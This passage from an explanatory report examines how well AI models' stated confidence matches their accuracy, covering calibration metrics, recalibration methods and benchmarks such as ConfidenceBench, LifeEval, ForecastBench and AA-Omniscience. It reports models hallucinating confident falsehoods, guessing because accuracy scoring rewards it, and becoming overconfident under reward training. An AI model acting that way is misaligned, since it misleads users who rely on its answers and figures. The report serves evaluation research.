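AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank solved problems above unsolved ones. Nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the solved problem had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. For example, the three successes in the 0.80–0.89 band each outrank the 72 failures in lower bands and tie with the five in their own, so each scores 74.5 out of 78. Adding the scores for all nine successes gives 507.5 out of 702, or 0.72. Using the individual forecasts instead of the bands gives 0.714.

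The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were poor as probabilities but meaningful as a ranking. The ranking might help a mathematician choose where to spend time.

The second half of that conclusion is shaky, as their appendix shows. There were only nine successes, and they were not all independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When the researchers resampled the data with related problems kept together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Half the conjectures on the list were obscure and half were moderately well known. In the better-known half, the model solved only one problem, to which it had given its lowest forecast, 0.50. The study also doesn't record how much effort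 went into each problem. If the system worked harder on the problems it was more confident about, that alone would make it succeed more often on them.

The finding of overconfidence is much more robust. The researchers counted the results in four ways, with different rules for the doubtful problems, and ECE stayed between 0.49 and 0.52.

The study's results may not hold for the model in general, because the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection doesn't excuse the overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time whether or not anyone discards the forecasts below 50%. But the study didn't test the model's forecasts on problems it rated below 50%. If the model gives 2% to problems it can't solve, a list with many such problems would yield a much lower ECE and probably a higher AUROC. The event being forecast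 was also loosely defined. The original list assumed several weeks of work by an investigator, while the paper describes "one or two focused sessions", and the probability of success should differ between the two.

### What goes wrong with ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most widely reported measure of calibration, but specialists have criticized it for years. Lane catalogues 82 metrics and lists seven faults in ECE.

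A basic complaint is that the tester has to choose the bands, which the literature calls bins. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) tried different numbers of bins on the output of an image classifier, using a version of ECE that weights each bin by its width instead of its number of items. The result was fairly stable with all 1.28 million images, but it varied enormously within single categories of about 1,300 images, and there was no evident way to tell which number of bins was right. The researchers note that this freedom lets an analyst "fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)", which is a drawback in any metric a regulator might use. The minimum precaution for an outside evaluator is to fix the bins before seeing the data.

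In the conjecture study, merging all five bands into one leaves ECE at 0.513, because every band errs in the same direction. Putting each of the 87 forecasts in its own bin would raise ECE to about 0.58, but it would no longer measure calibration, since a single forecast of 0.6 is always off by either 0.4 or 0.6.

Wide bins hide errors that point in opposite directions. Suppose a bin runs from 80% to 90%. Half of its answers carry 81% confidence and are right 91% of the time, and the other half carry 89% and are right 79% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap, although every confidence figure is off by ten points and the more confident answers are less accurate. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but they would not help with a system that gives 85% confidence to equal numbers of medical and legal answers and is right on 95% of one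 and 75% of the other. That system meets the definition of calibration, and only testing the two subjects separately would reveal the difference.

Narrow bins cause a different problem, because they contain fewer answers and ECE is biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, we expect 16 to be right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, and the average gap in a bin like this is about 0.07. With 200 answers in the bin, it is about 0.02. Had the conjecture forecasts been perfectly calibrated, the five bands would still have produced an ECE of about 0.08 on average, which is far too small to explain the measured 0.513. But if one system scores 0.05 and another 0.08 on a few hundred questions, the difference may be due to chance. If the systems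 answered different numbers of questions, the bias also favors the one that answered more.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated systems. It also led to poor choices among three correction methods. For ten image classifiers, standard ECE identified the same best method as a more careful estimate only three times.

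Some of ECE's faults have nothing to do with sample size. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets a perfect ECE, which makes it a poor target for developers. Lane also notes that ECE depends on the scale of the probabilities. If a system gives 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates is less than one percentage point.

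### Other ways to pool

The smallest change is to keep the bins but choose them better. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when every bin held the same number of items than when every bin had the same width. They recommend two estimators. The first estimates the expected bias in each bin and subtracts it, and it did better on perfectly calibrated models. The second keeps adding bins while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, assuming that a dip is probably noise. It did better on miscalibrated models and agreed with the careful estimate in seven of the ten cases. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the bias and the number of bins that minimizes those limits.

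Smoothed measures do away with bin edges. They estimate accuracy at 80% confidence from all the answers, giving the most weight to those near 80%, and so produce a continuous curve to compare with the diagonal. An answer whose confidence moves from 79.9% to 80.1% hardly moves this curve, whereas with ordinary bins it changes bins and may shift the result abruptly. The tester still has to decide how wide "near" is, however, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that this is the choice of bin width in another form. *V-ECE* (2026) instead replaces bins with a fitted correction function. To get the average gap exactly right, the function only has to identify correctly whether the system is over- or underconfident at each confidence level, which is easier to learn from limited data than the size of the error.

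Cumulative measures require no choice of bins or other tuning. The tester sorts the items from lowest to highest confidence and plots a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of items. For a calibrated system, the total fluctuates around zero. Where a system is overconfident, the line slopes down, and its steepness shows by how much. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarise the graph by its furthest distance from zero, or by the distance between its highest and lowest points. They prove that both figures shrink to zero for a calibrated system as the test grows, while ECE with very narrow bins may not.

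On the 87 conjectures, the line falls almost all the way and ends at −0.513, so its furthest distance from zero is 0.513, the same as ECE. Their formula for the noise implies that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have strayed only about 0.06 on average. The cumulative approach seems the best default for a formal test, but the furthest distance would not reveal a system that is overconfident in one narrow range, underconfident in the next and so on, because the line would zigzag without getting far from zero. The zigzag would be visible on the graph.

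An evaluator who can't decide how to group forecasts into confidence bands can simply publish each confidence level with its outcome. Khaitan and colleagues print all 100 forecasts, so readers can replace the five bands with their own.

### Repairing the numbers

Recalibration adjusts a trained system's confidence using a record of its past results. The best-known method, temperature scaling, comes from Guo and colleagues. A network that sorts images gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 become 72%, 27% and 1%. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one number, T. With T = 2, they become 2, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities even out to 57%, 35% and 8%. The engineer picks the T that gives the best log score on examples kept out of training.

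This one number cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised ECE to 25.49%.

The label with the highest logit still has the highest logit after division, so the system gives the same answers and its accuracy does not change. With only two possible outcomes, the order of the items doesn't change either, so AUROC stays exactly where it was. (With three or more labels a few items may swap places, because the new confidence also depends on the runners-up.)

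Temperature scaling would not have corrected the conjecture forecasts. Dividing the logit by T can pull a two-way forecast towards 50% but never past it, and forecasts that start above 50% would have to fall to near 10% to be calibrated. An older method, Platt scaling, can do this because it also adds a constant to the logit, which multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor. Dividing the model's odds by 16 turns the average forecasts in the five bands into about 6%, 9%, 14%, 23% and 36%, which makes nine expected successes in all.

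| Forecasts for the 87 problems | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.9 | 0.714 |
| 50% every time | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10.3% every time | 0 | 0.093 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The model's own, odds divided by 16 | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0.30 | 0.714 |

ECE falls almost to zero, while AUROC doesn't change. The Brier score is only slightly better than that of the constant forecast, so the ranking, if it is real, adds little by this measure.

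The repaired row overstates how well the method works, because the 16 comes from the same nine successes used to test it. A fair test would need new conjectures similar to the old ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for correction and testing come from the same source. If successes become rarer or more common, the correction can go wrong, which matters a great deal in the search for rare threats.

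Even on the original problems, a correction can be right overall and wrong for a particular group of problems. Dawid noted that recalibrated weather forecasts may likewise look calibrated overall and still fail on a particular selection of days. After division by 16, the forecasts for the conjectures imply about four successes among the 46 better-known ones that were still open and between five and six among the 46 obscure ones. The model solved one better-known conjecture and eight obscure ones. With numbers this small, the differences could be luck, but a mathematician interested only in the better-known problems would have reason to doubt the corrected forecasts too.

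## Whether language models' stated confidence can be trusted

Before evaluators can score or correct a language model's confidence, they have to obtain it in one of three ways. They can read the probabilities the model computes for its words, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. People call all three results confidence, but they measure different things and can differ for the same answer.

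### Three ways to get a number

Token probabilities are a fair measure of confidence when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, but many recent models write out their reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated percentages in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Also, OpenAI's o3 returned no token probabilities, DeepSeek's were unusable, and the interface for GPT-4o showed only the five most likely tokens. In the three models they could compare, the stated percentages were usually a little better calibrated and the token probabilities were higher.

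Agreement among repeated samples measures how consistent a model's answers are, but consistent answers can be wrong. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may give that date every time, producing 100% agreement. Agreement also depends on the temperature setting, since runs at a temperature near zero almost always agree. With longer answers, someone has to decide which differently worded ones count as the same.

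Asking a model how confident it is takes only one run. But the model generates the percentage as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure may reflect how people write about certainty as much as the chance that the answer is correct.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write this answer next | An interface that returns them | Written reasoning pushes them towards 100% |
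| Repeated samples | How settled the answer is | Any interface, many runs | A fixed mistake looks like certainty |
| Stated confidence | What the model writes when asked | Any interface, one run | May follow habit or the wording of the request |

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Three of the 15 are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort.) Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, 50 in each of four categories. Some ask the model to picture a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Others need precise arithmetic, or a particular word from a well-known book. The last category is meant to be unknowable, for example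 the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered everything three times.

The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly says 25% is right a quarter of the time, at a cost of 0.75², and wrong three-quarters of the time, at a cost of 0.25²:

0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The table lists them below the best performers. Its fourth column shows the score each model would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

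| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
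| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Scoring worse than guessing is a less serious failure than it sounds, because a guesser who is right 25% of the time gets a good (low) Brier score by always stating 25% confidence. A model that is right 58% of the time and always states 58% confidence gets a worse score, 0.244. A fairer test compares each model's score with what it would get by always stating its own average accuracy. On that test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained something by varying their confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly worse off. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's answers carried either about 25% confidence or at least 80%, and the high-confidence answers were often wrong.

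The best models gained a lot, so their percentages contained real information. Some of that information may be easy to produce, since a model can do so just by identifying unanswerable questions, such as one about a Madrid kiosk, and assigning 25% to those and a high percentage to the others.

A refusal counts as a random answer with 25% confidence. This is sensible because dropping refusals would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, and most of those were over copyright, which is unrelated to uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time and scored 0.133, where lower is better. If its refusals scored the expected 0.1875 each, it scored about 0.12 on the questions it answered.

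The human tester was one volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The gap of 0.002 between the volunteer and the two leading models is a tie, and the volunteer had the lowest ECE of all. The human results are also inconsistent, since the volunteer's scores in the four equal categories average 66%, but the reported overall accuracy is 70.5%.

On the unknowable questions, the better models gave their confidence as 25% but were right far more often, while the human answered 28% correctly. The researchers call this underconfidence. It may also mean that the answer options hinted at the correct answers, which outsiders can't check because the questions are private. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, so the models may have taken the figure from there. The researchers accept that the percentages may partly reflect the prompt's framing, and that 200 English multiple-choice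 questions may be weak evidence about long answers or conversations.

### Hard questions and easy ones

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but a different mix of tests would have produced different averages. On 86 logic problems from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, o3 was 76% confident and 98% right.

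Law problems and reading passages differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the LifeEval test was designed to vary only the difficulty. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, while guessing within one year is hard for almost anyone.

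With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

The averages combine models that differ widely in calibration. Five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, guessed ages about as well as six ordinary chat models but were better calibrated. Their ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder, using a slope that equals 1 when confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

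Memory may account for part of this. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, to check answers for signs that the models knew the life tables. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers but almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were still well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063. The hard-easy pattern also remained when the researchers kept only the answers without such signs.

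Psychologists described the same hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s, and it can appear even without miscalibration. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and reports 80% confidence. Over many ten-question tests, it will look 20 points overconfident on those where it got six right and 20 points underconfident on those where it got all ten, though the scores differ only by luck. The effect also appears if the system has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, but reports 70% on all of them because it can't distinguish the two kinds. This system is perfectly calibrated but poor at discrimination, so it will look overconfident on the hard half and underconfident on the easy half.

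LifeEval rules out luck as an explanation, because its difficulty is based on life tables, not on scores. Not knowing the difficulty is also a weak explanation, since the question states the margin. Random error in the percentages would mostly average out, but a model that should say 10% has more room to err upwards than downwards, which could explain some of the 25-point gap on the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues favour a related account, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. That may well be right, but it is still a real defect, because a user who is told 34% when the true chance is 10% is misinformed.

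### An exam built from failures

Selection distorts calibration figures more strongly in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs' set of 2,500 very hard academic questions and one of the best-known sources of such figures. Its leaderboard calculates calibration error from the confidence that models state. The calculation squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. These are the three most accurate models on the leaderboard, with the error each would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

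| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

When the exam first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80. Much of the fall in error since then comes from higher accuracy, which reduces the calibration error of a model that always claims certainty. Accuracy alone does not explain the second-placed model's error of 20, which is the lowest on the leaderboard and less than half that of the third-placed model, whose accuracy is nearly the same. Good calibration on one set of questions does not necessarily carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came joint first on ConfidenceBench with an ECE of 0.086, or about nine points, but on this exam it behaves almost as if it were always certain.

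The exam also makes models look worse calibrated than they are. Its organisers considered only questions that several leading models had failed or, if multiple-choice, had answered no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. On an exam made of the 20 it missed, it would score zero with 80% confidence. The filtering most affects the models used for it, but later models probably share some of their mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. Scale Labs has removed errors that readers reported, and on 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, its partner in the project, released a further cleaned version.

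### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events and are scored once the results are known. The systems cannot have memorised the answers, because the events have not happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from templates applied to series such as share prices. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

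Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are the standard of comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By July 2026, the institute was reporting that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and was the first to rank above their median forecast on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

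The institute adds that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment across different sets of questions. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Critics' more basic objection is that systems can see the market price when they answer a market question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasting, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reached a similar view from the scores. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they were given and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to doing so, so this criticism applies to the humans as well.

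A model can give well-calibrated numbers by copying a good market price, without any knowledge of its own. The leading entries also involve more than a model answering a question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times, supplies it with market prices or base rates, averages the results and corrects them by Platt scaling, separately for each source of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, mentions a system that beat the human crowd only after a correction of this kind, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive. These scores show what a well-built pipeline can do, but they are weak evidence about how far to trust the percentage a chatbot gives when someone asks it a question.

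*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The paper compares this with scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, but those scores come from other questions, which may have been easier.

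### Knowledge or a habit of speech

One view is that a model's stated percentage reflects, even if only roughly, something the model has worked out about its answer. The opposing view is that the model sounds sure out of habit, whether its answer is right or wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, concludes that stated confidence is a better indicator of which model is answering than of whether the answer is right. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", and six models had to match each answer to its writer and give a confidence. Across about 670 matching sessions, confidence correlated positively with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and weakly (0.12). The correlation was about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, between −0.14 and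 −0.27, so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Each model's confidence stayed within its own narrow range, with averages from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw the texts without any description of where they came from, its confidence averaged 64% and it was right 63% of the time. Across all its matching sessions, however, its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

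Three texts are a very small basis for a general conclusion, even if the models read them many times. Lee also chose the texts to mislead, since the teenager wrote the most formal and hedged answer. A model that treats formality as a sign of age will give wrong answers with high confidence, which could by itself produce a negative correlation. The matches within a session also depend on one another, so the tests on these correlations overstate their significance.

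Rounding has little effect on the accuracy of stated confidence, though it is also taken as a sign of habit. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' percentages were multiples of five, as people's often are. Rounding a probability to the nearest five points moves it by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. A model that gives 80% for every answer is a much bigger problem.

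LifeEval is the better test of the two views because it varies the true probability and measures whether confidence changes with it. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed, as would be expected if it were a habit, while DeepSeek-R1's closely tracked the true probability. Whether stated confidence can be trusted therefore depends on the model, and probably also on the kind of question. A one-year margin is obviously hard, but Lee's texts contain no sign that the model's stereotype is wrong, and the same mistaken belief can produce both the answer and the confidence in it.

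### How training can inflate confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text. The training penalty for each token is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving honest probabilities. Developers then train it further with rewards for good answers, which changes the incentive. Suppose the model estimates that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. If only a right answer is rewarded, choosing A every time gets more reward than choosing it 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, and repeated samples almost always agree, even though A is still right only 70% of the time. Lee cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026), which found that training on example answers tended to leave confidence calibrated, while reward-based methods made models overconfident.

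A reward for correct answers also does not depend on the confidence percentage the model states, so it does not correct a figure that is too high. Michael and colleagues suggest that training may push the figure up if the rewards come from human ratings and people prefer confident answers.

Rewarding calibration directly is an obvious remedy, but a model learns only from the confidence levels it states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a scheme that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The incentive is correct, because on a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 30% earns 0.09 points on average and stating 95% earns −0.33. But in three open models, fewer than 5% of answers carried a confidence below 50% before this training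 began, even though many were wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on each number is limited by how often the model already states it, so training has very little to reinforce if the model states 30% only once in 100 answers.

When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model's stated confidence moved between a few high values that averaged out to about the right level, but it became no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

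Their own method adds a stage beforehand that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model tries each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which still averages 40%. The model solves many questions every time or never, so 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. To correct this, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reward-based training methods, this improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same. Most of those tests used Qwen3-8B, so it is unknown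 whether the method would work as well on the largest commercial models.

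## Declining to answer and the scoring of wrong answers

Most chatbot users never see a confidence percentage, only an answer or a statement that the model doesn't know. Most tests give no credit for that statement, and without credit developers have no reason to train models to make it.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. It therefore maximizes its expected score by answering every question, even when it has only a 1% chance of being right.

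In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

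The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above some confidence t sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a confidence threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% therefore requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. A penalty of 1 point implies a threshold of 50%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is plain accuracy. A tester can create the same incentives by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and t points for abstaining.

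Like a proper scoring rule, the penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for acting on its honest probability of being correct, but it records only whether that probability was above or below the threshold for answering. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

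### Do benchmarks keep hallucination going?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the stage when a model learns to predict text, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the paper argues that hallucinations persist because developers compare models on leaderboards that count such an admission as a failure. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it below an answer containing errors.

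Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests achieves little while the main tests still reward guessing. They want the main tests changed so that each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer and a model can adjust to it. They call this an "open rubric".

Their 2026 paper tested the idea on four models with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the double check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. When the prompt also included the scoring rule, GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the double check and 0.30 with it. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, even though the prompt included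 the scoring rule.

The mathematics of guessing is hard to dispute, but it describes scores, not how developers use them. The experiment shows which kind of scoring makes a remedy look good, but not that any company rejected a remedy because it scored badly. Kalai and colleagues also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They fell while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so pressure from leaderboards can't be decisive. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they first made the argument, which places much of the responsibility on test designers. Developers can train models to abstain whatever the leaderboards count, as GPT-5-mini suggests.

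The researchers concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use. A model might abstain sensibly in a test with stated penalties and still give confident guesses in conversation. The right penalty also varies, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. For some tasks, any penalty may be a mistake. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of coding, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

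### AA-Omniscience

Penalizing wrong answers makes more sense for factual recall, and Artificial Analysis built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or discards those that are ambiguous or that test knowledge of the source instead of the subject. For example, it rewrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020, and it discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The company also tries the questions on leading models to keep the set difficult, so the error rates are much higher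 than users would see on everyday questions.

Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Two measures follow:

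Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score uses the one-point penalty, so its threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

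Scores have risen so much since then that Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most net scores fell as a result, though no model had got worse. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also compares models' scores on the 600 questions the company published at launch with their scores on the private ones. If developers had trained on the public questions, models should do better on them. Across 86 models, the two net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public score was on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread training on the public questions, but the comparison could miss a single model that was trained on them, and it would not reveal a leak that affected public and private questions equally.

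### Two rankings of the same models

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, now leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of all the questions wrong. It failed to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding in the published figures means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%.

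The rankings differ because the denominator of the hallucination rate includes only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it shrinks as the model's knowledge grows. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it is more useful and makes no more errors. A very knowledgeable model may therefore have a high hallucination rate but give few wrong answers.

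Even so, the Gemini models make fewer errors. With a rate of 4%, they can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable. They also answer fewer questions, possibly because they know less. Every model other than Fable has a net score of 64 or below, so a model with a 4% rate can have an accuracy of at most about 66%. The table compares Fable with a hypothetical model that has a 4% rate and 60% accuracy, which would get 1.6% of the questions wrong.

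| Points lost per wrong answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 46 |

Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated a heavier penalty, so the lower rows may understate how well it would do. The table still shows how much the choice of model depends on how much harm an error would do. Accuracy and net score are useful to someone who wants as many facts as possible and can spot a wrong one. The cautious model would be better for someone who will act on the answer unchecked, in a field where one error outweighs several right answers.

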